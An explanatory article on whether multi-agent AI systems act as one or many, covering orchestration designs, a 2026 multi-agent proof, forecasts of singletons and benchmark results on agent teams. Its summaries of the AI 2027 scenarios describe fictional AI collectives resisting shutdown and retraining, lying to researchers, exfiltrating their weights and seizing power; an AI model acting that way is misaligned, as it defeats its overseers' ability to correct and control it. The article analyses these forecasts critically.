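# Whether AI systems that split into many specialised agents merge or fragment

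## What does it mean for an AI to split, merge or fragment?

Developers can run one trained AI system as many copies at once, give each copy part of a job and combine the results. The copies may have different tools, memories and users. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have asked whether such a group acts as one system or splits into several, and whether AIs that began separately could merge. They often mean different things by "one AI".

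In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 AI agents, running at the same time, which arrived at the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine headlined its article *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, but mentioned 10,000 autonomous agents in the first sentence. Whether this was one AI or 10,000 depends on what one counts, so we first need to define a few terms.

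### Models, instances and agents

OpenAI trained a *model*, which is defined by its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to any input. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and its *context* is the information in front of it while it works, such as instructions, messages, notes and search results. Two instances of the same model have identical weights, but their contexts may have nothing in common.

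"Copy" is a loose word here, because an instance of a model isn't tied to one machine. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that one chip can serve many conversations at once, while a single conversation can move between servers in New York, Texas and California. They use the term "virtual instance" for the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the calculation runs. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right place to look for a mind. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread, which can continue even if the model changes partway through. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, argues that one cluster of chips running many interwoven chats could host many minds or at most one, and sees no clear way to decide. But splitting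 and merging are mostly questions about how systems act, and the instance is a good enough unit for answering them.

An *agent* is an instance that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts and gives a task. An *orchestrator* is the agent that divides the work, assigns it and combines the results. A *team* is any set of agents working in the same setting, with or without a leader. A *specialised agent* is one whose prompt, tools, memory or training limit it to one kind of work.

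### How a split happens

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to check an application's login code for security holes. In the setup described in developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the agent compares the request with short descriptions of the available subagents, which might include a code reviewer and a test runner. It then writes a prompt for each subagent it selects, and that prompt is the only way it can pass information to the subagent.

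The subagent starts with a fresh context that contains the prompt, its own standing instructions, the project's general notes and a list of the tools it may use. It does not have the orchestrator's conversation with the programmer, the orchestrator's instructions, or anything the orchestrator has already looked up. If the programmer mentioned earlier that an oddity in the code is deliberate, and the orchestrator leaves this out of the prompt, the subagent will probably report the oddity as a bug.

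The subagent may now read dozens of files, but it returns only one final message, and the rest stays in its own transcript. The orchestrator may condense that message further before the programmer sees it. Developers can also give a reviewer read-only access to files, or run it on a different model from the orchestrator's, in which case the two do not share weights. After a subagent reports back, the system keeps its transcript for 30 days by default and can resume the subagent with its full history.

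*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that whoever copies an agent must choose whether to copy the weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far. A copy that includes the conversation starts out nearly identical to the original, while a subagent with a fresh context starts with almost none of the information the original has.

That ignorance can be useful. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) explains that an agent doing five independent subtasks in a row wastefully carries its whole record of the first four into the fifth. Five subagents would each carry only one record and could work at the same time, though the benefits and drawbacks of using a team vary a great deal with the task. Slides from UT Austin give another reason, which is that a reviewer with a fresh context did not choose the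 design under review, so it can criticise the design without contradicting its own earlier work.

In 2025, engineers often decided how to divide an AI system into agents. Epoch AI describes a research tool in which Anthropic's staff wrote the roles into the prompts by hand, including a "citations subagent", and set how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected that models would instead be trained to choose how many subagents a task needs. This shift had begun by early 2026. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 subagents of its own.

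### Ways of organising a team

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends an orchestrator with subagents as the starting point for most uses. The weakness of this arrangement is that all information passes through the orchestrator. If the subagent checking security finds a flaw that matters to the subagent checking the overall design, it has to report the flaw to the orchestrator, which must recognise that it matters and pass it on. Details get lost after a few such handoffs.

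In a team of peers, agents take tasks from a common queue. Each agent stays on for many tasks and through experience becomes a specialist in its own part of the work. But the agents cannot easily see one another's half-finished results, and two of them may edit the same file in incompatible ways.

In a shared workspace, all agents read and write the same files or notes, so they don't need a coordinator. Each agent can use the others' discoveries immediately, and the work continues if any one agent stops. The typical failure is a loop in which two agents keep responding to each other's comments on a finding, using computing power without making progress. Anthropic recommends building in a rule for when to stop.

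Two other designs are common. In a message bus, agents subscribe to the topics they handle, and a router forwards each message to the right subscribers. Developers can add new agents without changing how the old ones are connected, but a message that the router misroutes disappears without a crash to alert anyone. The simplest design is a pair in which one agent produces work and the other checks it. This design fails if nobody has told the checker what counts as good work, because it will then approve almost anything.

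These designs differ mainly in what information each agent gets and when. OpenAI's run combined several of them. Staff made the first split, assigning some groups the versions of the problem that require proving that fluid motion always stays smooth, and other groups the versions that require disproving it. Agents could message others in their own group. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and add them to new prompts. The group that found the solution had this kind of help.

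### Four levels at which AIs can be one or many

How we count AIs can have legal consequences. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult a GPT model from OpenAI and a cluster of small Qwen agents from China, and at some point the group connects the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, the Qwen agents no longer exist and no system reports making that decision. The question is then whether the original Claude and its copies count as one culprit or eighteen.

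It helps to ask the question separately for weights, information, goals, and ownership or control. For example, two haulage companies bidding against each other for a supermarket contract might both rent the same model from the same developer to prepare their bids.

If we count AIs by their weights, there is one. The model will tend to make the same mistakes for both firms, so if it underestimates fuel costs, both bids will probably come in too low. The essay *The Pando Problem* compares this kind of unity to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Biologists can reasonably call the whole grove a single organism, even though cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing.

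If we count AIs by the information they share, there are at least two, because each firm's agents see that firm's costs and none of the rival's. Figures from Beckmann and Butlin suggest how sharp the boundary around a context is. When Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, generates the 101st token of a text (a token is a word or part of a word), it draws on 64,000 links to the earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Agents in a team are usually connected only by written messages. In the Navier–Stokes effort, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were extremely long, most of what each agent worked out never left its own context.

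Even when two customers' conversations are kept separate, information from both may end up in the weights of a later model, because developers may train it on what customers did with earlier ones. This possibility came up in the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from that work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It said it was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but it could not rule this out.

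The haulage firms have two AIs again if we count by goals, since each firm has told its agents to win the contract for that firm. Arbel and colleagues think this level matters most for the law. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If each cares only about her own success, punishing Anna for something Betty did will not deter Betty. If each is content so long as either of them gets her way, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. The argument seems right about deterrence, but counting AIs by their goals is hard, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet determine a model's goals from its weights. Instructions are also only one source of an agent's goals. Both firms' agents start with general aims, such as being honest, that the developer trained into the model.

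Ownership or control, the last of the four, also gives a count of two AIs, because each firm can start, instruct and stop its own agents. But the developer could retrain or withdraw the model both firms use, so the two AIs are less separate than they look from inside either firm. Amazon's Alexa is a real example of this layering. It is Amazon's product, but according to Arbel and colleagues it runs on a custom build of Anthropic's Claude.

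"Merge" and "fragment" therefore have a different meaning at each level.

| Level | Merging | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers combine several models into one, or users of different models all switch to the same one | Developers retrain one model into several different versions |
| Information | Agents come to share messages, notes or memory | Agents work from separate contexts or lose contact |
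| Goals | Agents come to pursue the same ends | Agents come to pursue different or opposed ends |
| Ownership or control | One person, firm or agent comes to direct them all | Direction passes to several people, firms or agents |

Whether OpenAI's 10,000 agents count as one system or many depends on the criterion. They were one system in terms of control, but thousands in terms of information. They were nearly one in terms of weights, because the agents all ran on a single internal model, which staff replaced during the run with a further-trained version. A different model, GPT‑6 Astra, then spent another 17 hours turning the finished proof into a form that a computer can check. The agents are harder to classify by their goals, because some groups were trying to prove what others were trying to disprove. But this opposition was part of the plan, and OpenAI would have its answer whichever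 side succeeded.

### Merging at one level while fragmenting at another

The levels can change independently, and in opposite directions. Suppose the two haulage companies started with models from different developers and then switched to the same one. Their AIs would have merged by weights but would compete as much as before. If one company then bought the other, control would merge immediately. The goals would merge only when someone rewrote the agents' instructions, and until then the two sets of agents might keep undercutting each other. The information would merge when someone joined the databases, perhaps months later. If the merged company instead retrained its model into separate versions for routing, pricing and customer complaints, and had all three write to one workspace, it would fragment the weights while merging the information.

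Two terms common in discussions of the long run need the same care. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic could each be one. In a *multipolar world*, several powerful AIs, or their owners, hold power and none rules the rest.

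Both terms are mainly about control. OpenAI's agents all answered to one company, but they were not a singleton because the company has rivals and is subject to governments. Under Bostrom's definition, even a world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. A singleton "need not be monolithic" internally. It could contain many kinds of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and it could presumably run on a thousand different models. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with nobody in command, which would arise if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values. In that case, agents would merge by goals first, and this would produce the unity at the top.

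A multipolar world could run on one set of weights. If every government and large firm rented the same model, as the two haulage companies did, there would be a single AI if we counted sets of weights, but many armed competitors if we counted the parties using it.

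## What do forecasters and AI researchers expect?

In his 2005 note defining the singleton, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, though he didn't say when.

Part of Bostrom's case was historical. Humans have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and if the trend continues, it ends with a singleton, one body at the top. He also thought people might come to want a singleton, because independent powers may be unable to prevent arms races or a wasteful scramble for the resources of space. A catastrophe that made this obvious could win support for a world authority, much as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Finally, an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom also mentioned opposing forces,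 such as wider use of cryptography, which could make central control harder.

The historical trend is weak evidence. The number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945, and no international body can overrule the strongest of them. The argument from a decisive lead is better, but it requires one project to get very far ahead of the others.

### Could one project leave the rest behind?

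The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in 2011, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in ability, or "foom", once an AI could improve its own design and use each improvement to find the next. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he put the timescale at weeks or hours, and expected the resulting AI to develop quickly what would take humans decades. He also expected the jump to happen inside one project, whose AI would then be far smarter than anything else in the world. That project or its AI could presumably form a singleton if it chose.

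Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought many people would improve many technologies over decades or longer, with each invention providing a starting point for others, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for the railway. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources by world standards finds one big innovation in AI software and pulls ahead of everyone else. In 2014 Hanson raised the same objection to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

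Whether one team wins depends mainly on whether AI progress comes from thousands of modest improvements or one large insight. No team will find most of the improvements if there are thousands, and a team that falls behind can buy, copy or steal the ones it lacks. A team with the one large insight may win before anyone else understands it.

So far the record favours Hanson on this point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI may develop beyond human level, lists candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the year's results. The hypothesis is a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. The refutations, by AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, both came out in October 2026, which would be unlikely if one project were far ahead. Yudkowsky could reply that the jump has yet to come,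 since he predicted it for some point in AI's development and not for every stage.

### What did AI researchers tell Emerj?

Emerj, an AI market research company, asked 32 AI researchers with PhDs whether AI would unite or fragment. *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports that about 58% of the answers were fragmentation, 21% were unification and 21% were neither or both. The article is undated, but it describes the dispute between the US and China over 5G networks as current news, and one of its forecast periods starts in 2021, so the survey probably dates from around 2019 or 2020, well before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

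The percentages fit a group of 24 people, not 32. The 58% for fragmentation would be 14 of the 24, with five for unification and five for neither or both. In a group of 32, the closest possible shares are 56% and 59%. The smaller shares that Emerj gives for particular reasons, 17% and 13%, also fit 24, as four people and three. Perhaps eight of the 32 gave no answer that Emerj could classify.

Emerj's survey is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a poll. It had only 24 answers, so the share expecting fragmentation is very uncertain. If Emerj had drawn the respondents at random from all AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 76%, which is too wide to show that a majority expected fragmentation. The sample also doesn't look random. One respondent, Robin Hanson, is an economist who had been arguing for one side of the question since 2008.

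The most common argument for fragmentation, made by about four people, was competition. Firms want to keep their intellectual property and beat their rivals, and an AI built to maximise one firm's market value has little reason to join another's. James Hughes made a similar point about states, and thought a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with one from Google or Russia. Stephen Thaler expected coalitions of machines to form and dissolve, as human tribes have. Daniel Berleant saw no special reason for AIs to merge, since intelligent beings have always communicated while remaining individuals. Hanson thought coordination was very hard and that civilisation would not get better at it quickly enough for AIs to coordinate globally.

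Other respondents expected fragmentation for technical reasons. Roger Schank pointed out that a program for handicapping horse races needs to know a lot about horse racing, most of which is no use for running a business. Andras Kornai thought that specialised programs would beat humans in many fields, but that humans would likely remain unsurpassed in general intelligence.

On the other side, Roman Yampolskiy expected developers to converge on the best algorithms and on shared data, which would produce one superintelligence. Igor Baikalov thought an intelligent system would want order and efficient use of resources, and would see fragmentation as chaos. Eyal Amir also expected unification, because large companies with the most data would drive out the small ones. Emerj adds that serving one more customer costs a software company almost nothing, so a product that is only slightly better can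 take the whole market.

These people were answering different questions. Hughes was talking about who controls AI, Schank about what each program knows, and Yampolskiy about algorithms and data. All three could be right if every government ran a similar model for its own purposes. Emerj adds to the confusion by defining both AIs with competing goals and AIs built for separate tasks as fragmented.

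Progress in AI has badly weakened the technical arguments. OpenAI alone has since used AI to write hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and to find nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. General-purpose language models now do work that Schank would have given to separate programs. The arguments about competition and ownership have held up much better because they never depended on AI staying narrow.

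Emerj also noticed that nobody who expected AI to improve by slow "intelligence creep" expected it to unite. Only about five people expected unification, so this could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the 2008 debate, in which the argument for a single winner depended on a sudden jump.

### One company in front

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a jump might unfold month by month. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, chiefly DeepCent in China.

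"AI 2027" is a forecast written as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times normal speed. OpenBrain trains the model on research problems that a thousand copies must solve together. By September it has 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, organised as a company within the company. The human staff start to say "Agent-4 thinks" to refer to the whole collective.

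In the scenario AI 2027, copies of an AI system called Agent-4 act as a collective. They share weights and a memory made of long lists of numbers, which carries far more information than text and which people cannot read. The collective resists being shut down, for roughly the reason that companies do, although a single copy doesn't, because copies are shut down all the time in ordinary work. The collective's goals also differ from the ones OpenBrain, the company that built it, tried to train into it. When staff find evidence of this, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

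In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and 400,000 copies of Agent-5 work together as a "near-perfect hive mind". China's AI has different goals. After an arms race, the two countries agree to replace both systems with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together. The countries believe it will serve everybody, but it serves the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost all humans.

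In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain locks the shared memory, so Agent-4's copies have to message each other in English on Slack. Researchers then isolate older versions of the model and ask each one the same questions about its research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated to explain, an obvious lie that they can each choose without communicating. Their answers to follow-up questions contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer line of models. In this scenario, identical weights are enough for the copies to coordinate on the simplest lie, but they need a shared memory for anything more elaborate.

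Consensus-1 appears in this ending too, but here OpenBrain's side is honest. Because the two governments have no reason to trust each other, factories make chips that can run only the new AI, and both countries install them at the same pace under inspection. A side that cheats after moving 30% of its computing power to these chips has to fight that 30% as well as all of its rival's computing power. AI 2027 acknowledges that nobody can yet build an AI that reliably enforces a treaty. It argues that the ability would come with a solution to alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals their developers intend, because an AI that can be made to follow a developer's rules can also be made to follow a treaty. This argument leaves open whether the AI would keep to the compromise as it grew more capable.

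This forecast depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that there is one clear American leader, and in the slowdown ending the government also gives it most of the computing power of its five closest American rivals. The second is that progress is extremely fast, with only nine months between an AI that outperforms the best programmers and one that outperforms people at everything. The third is that when two systems remain, they can check each other's promises well enough to build a successor together. The authors were less certain of the dates than the title suggests. They called 2027 the most likely year, thought events in that year could run about five times slower or faster, and in July 2025 pushed their median date for the superhuman programmer back by a year and a half.

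Large teams of agents became useful sooner than in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that organisations made of copies of Agent-2, its model for January 2027, would not be very effective. OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem four months before that date. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof, while open-ended work has no such test. Because the agents relied on written messages, they were more like Agent-4 after OpenBrain locked its memory than like a hive mind.

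### Several companies close together

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has a single leading company, which looked doubtful at the start of 2026 because several American companies were competing for the lead. A second scenario from the group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), puts two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, one month behind the leader, OpenBrain. It also assumes that Agent-4 would fight back against a shutdown.

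In one scenario, an AI called Agent-4 runs cybersecurity at OpenBrain and expects the company to discover its real goals. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights the next time they try. DeepCent gives the stolen copy to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 has also drifted from its developers' goals, and the two AIs agree to cooperate in "something akin to a 'corporate merger'". Hundreds of thousands of instances of both models spread through DeepCent's operations and depend on each other's work, but the two models keep separate weights and goals. Each AI would betray the other if it could take power alone, so the arrangement lasts only because neither can.

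The companies merge as well, with NeuroMorph joining Elaris in return for 40% of the shares. They keep one main model, Elara-3, which turns out to have the goals its developers intended. The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, then shuts Agent-4 down. China freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but by then Agent-4 has secretly copied its weights to computers around the world. In November it publishes the weights everywhere it can and invites governments to run it. More than a dozen do, including those of Russia, India and Brazil.

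Ownership of Agent-4 is now as fragmented as it can be. Its copies still behave as one party because they have the same weights and the model has learned to protect its goals from anyone who tries to retrain it. This unity depends heavily on the assumption that the model can resist retraining. Developers already publish the weights of some models, and users can retrain them. If the dozen governments hosting Agent-4 could retrain their copies, each would soon have a different AI.

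Agent-4 and China's AI eventually put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and offer Elara-3 a deal. China's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 and its human allies get the remaining quarter and the Earth. Consensus-1 will enforce the deal, but making the necessary chips takes most of a year. Until then, the countries have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the chips still running, because inspectors can check those measures by eye.

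In the scenario, the number of developers matters mainly because it makes their AIs more varied. Having three leading American companies raises the chance that at least one builds an AI with the right goals, and also that at least one builds an AI with the wrong ones. Competition also brings powerful models to market earlier. One early product kills four hospital patients, and the public and the government start paying attention. Agent-4 and China's AI bargain early because progress is fast and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. Elara-3 and the US accept to avoid the destruction of an all-out conflict. The deal would not be possible without some way to verify promises.

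Both scenarios end with Consensus-1, but the second is not independent evidence for the first, because its lead author admitted to taking the idea from *AI 2027*. The lead author was still surprised by the shared ending, having tried one without Consensus-1 and run into problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both scenarios, found the sequence of crisis and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said that similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises.

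The two October results suggest that this scenario has predicted the number of leading developers better than *AI 2027* has. The merger it describes between rival companies' AIs has not happened yet. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had a single owner, so they did not need to bargain over whose goals to pursue.

### A company made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, reached a partly different conclusion by thinking about companies instead of arms races. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) asks what happens when AIs can do every job in a firm, from engineer to chief executive. He gave the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right, so it is best read as an argument about the direction in which full automation would push firms.

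The first difference from a human firm is that AI workers could be copied. Google could have a million engineers as good as its best one, and it could copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It could also replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Patel thinks this would end the problem of employees whose goals differ from the firm's.

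In Patel's scenario, specialised copies merge what they learn back into a central AI, "mega-Sundar", on which Google might sensibly spend $100 billion of computing a year. Mega-Sundar sends out copies made by distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a larger one. It then absorbs what they learn through summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal signals, or edits to its own weights. The copies would differ in their skills but share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take so little space to store. Patel gives a fair answer to Schank's point about horse racing when he notes that Llama-7B, a very small model, already stores more facts about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert knows.

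Patel thinks a single giant firm could take over the economy, but that this is not inevitable. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because some work is cheaper to organise inside a company than to buy on the market. AIs would greatly reduce the cost of internal coordination, so firms should grow much larger. But a firm that plans everything internally can lose touch with what its customers want, and profit and loss correct it in a way that no internal measure can. Information could then merge almost completely inside each firm while ownership stays divided among several firms.

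In Patel's account, the number of developers matters less than how hard it is to coordinate and how strong the market's feedback is. Verification remains a problem for shareholders, who would know about as much as they do today while the AIs running the firm knew everything. Patel expects that gap to widen and doesn't offer a way to close it.

Copying AI systems now works much as Patel described, but merging them is much less advanced. Agents still share their work through written messages and prompts, as they did in the Navier–Stokes run, which is far from a central mind absorbing everything its copies have seen. Firms might keep using written messages for a reason found in Patel's footnotes: having to write a short message forces the sender to work out what matters, and a direct link between models would remove that pressure.

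The claim that copies would have no conflicting interests is also weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that copies with different jobs and histories keep wanting the same things.

### Central direction or a market of agents

Patel's firm has a planner inside and a market outside. Genewein and colleagues ask whether a planner or a market would organise large groups of human-level AIs. They treat such groups as one of four routes to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other three routes are more computing power, new methods, and AIs that improve AI.

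The main argument for central direction is that AIs can exchange information much faster than people can. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only so many people and read only so many reports. An AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee. If the employees are copies of one model, they may already share its aims. An automated company like this could count as an agent in its own right, with beliefs and goals that belong to no single member.

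In a market, agents respond to prices and auctions for their own local reasons, and together they solve problems that none of them understands, without a planner. Eric Drexler's proposal for AI as a collection of services has a similar structure, and so does "patchwork AGI", in which a network of narrower agents has general ability. Genewein and colleagues don't predict which form of organisation will prevail. They think it is better to ask which form will arise in which circumstances, and how people could influence that.

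The answer depends largely on whether agents gain from being different. People achieve more in groups partly because they divide the work and partly because they know different things. If AIs benefit from real specialisation, they will have something to trade, and a market makes sense. If one general model does every job about as well as a specialist could, a planner can start more copies of it. Genewein and colleagues report that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial. Developers give a general model different prompts, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel. OpenAI's run fits this description, since its groups had different assignments but the same model. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this will last, and whether a group of near-identical models can achieve much that one of them could not.

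The present evidence therefore leans towards central direction within a single developer's team of agents. We can infer little from it about how many such teams there will be, which depends more on their cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then run a team like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That would make a singleton harder to form, because so many people would have capable AI.

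The exception is any contest decided by who has the best model. Genewein and colleagues cite cyber-defence, where cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. A thousand-dollar team of agents offers little protection against an opponent with a newer model and a billion dollars to spend. Only organisations that can afford the newest models would be serious competitors in such a contest, and their number could stay small however cheap older models become.

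## When do many agents do better than one?

A planner has reason to start a thousand agents, and agents have reason to form a market, only if they get more done together than one agent would alone. Researchers have compared teams of agents with single agents on finance, programming, puzzles and general knowledge, and the teams' performance ranged from much better to much worse.

Splitting a job among agents mainly fragments information, since each agent sees only part of what a single agent would have seen, but it also saves time. Epoch AI reports that parallel work cut the time Anthropic's research tool needed for complex questions by up to 90%.

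Splitting work among agents also gives each one a fresh context. A model works better with a short, relevant context than with a long, cluttered one, so a team can make good use of more tokens than one agent can. On Anthropic's own test, the research tool's team beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the extra tokens. Some jobs are too long for one context. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, and their compiler could build the core of Linux for three types of processor.

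A team can also try several approaches at once, and its owner can give the easy parts to a smaller, cheaper model. But agents use tokens on messages, repeat each other's work and pass on each other's mistakes. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, so a team may have much less variety than its size suggests.

### How large should a team be?

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours. Ten of those hours have to happen in sequence, perhaps because someone must settle on a plan before anyone can start. A team of n agents can share the other 90 hours equally. Each agent also adds 0.1 hour, or six minutes, of coordination, while the others wait. The job then takes this many hours:

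T(n) = 10 + 90/n + 0.1n

| Agents | Hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 20.9 |
| 1,000 | 110.1 |

As the team grows, each agent's share of the work shrinks and coordination takes longer. Total time is lowest when the two are equal, at n = √(90/0.1) = 30. A team of 100 is slower than a team of ten, and a team of 1,000 is slower than one agent. No team can finish in under ten hours.

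Large teams make sense when the job is longer or coordination takes less time. If coordination takes six minutes per agent, 1,000 agents would be the best number for a job with 100,000 hours of divisible work. For 1,000 agents to be the best number for the original job, coordination would have to take about a third of a second per agent.

The formula tends to favour teams because it assumes that each new agent adds the same amount of coordination. If every agent has to consult every other, the number of pairs grows much faster than the team, from 435 pairs with 30 agents to 4,950 with 100. The formula also leaves out cost. Thirty agents finish in 16 hours, but their owner still pays for at least 100 hours of work.

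### What messages leave out

Messages can lose information as well as take time. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this point with a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

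I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can't reveal more about the answer than the material they came from. Whatever a team can work out from M, an agent with C could work out too, by writing the same messages and then reading them.

This argument compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but real models fall short of both. For example, they often overlook a fact buried in the middle of a long text. Tran and Kiela accept that a team can do better in such cases if its messages pick out the facts a single agent would have missed. Their argument also assumes that C fits in a single context. If 45 agents have each read different source code for hours, there may be no context large enough to hold all of it.

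Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts, such as the population of the town where a certain film's director was born. The single agent and each team had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning, before it answers. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, and the best team design, a debate between two agents, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but the models hardly reason at that budget. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

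The questions were short enough for one context and needed no work in the outside world, so using a team of agents could add little. The questions are still a useful check on claims that favour teams without accounting for token use.

### Gains of 81% and losses of 70%

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a broader comparison, using tasks in which agents have to use tools and react to what they find. They tested 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and five ways of organising the work, and kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. One way was to use a single agent, and the other four used teams. In an independent team, agents worked alone and a last step joined their outputs. A centralised team had an orchestrator, a decentralised team had agents debate as peers, and a hybrid team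 had an orchestrator and also let the agents message each other.

The table gives a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team. For example, a gain of 80.8% on the finance tasks means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
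| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The finance tasks suited a team of agents because they divided naturally into separate parts. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

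By contrast, crafting an item in Minecraft involves little work that can be divided among agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall, which took three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents contributed nothing, and their messages used up tokens that the third could have used for reasoning.

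Epoch AI expected most economically valuable work to divide well enough for teams, but only one of these six benchmarks clearly did. The token budgets were tiny, though, averaging 4,800 per attempt for the whole team. The number of turns grew roughly as team size to the power 1.7, so Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, each agent had too few tokens left for its own reasoning. That limit depends heavily on the budget, and a team with millions of tokens could grow much larger before reaching it.

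### Is there a point where teams stop helping?

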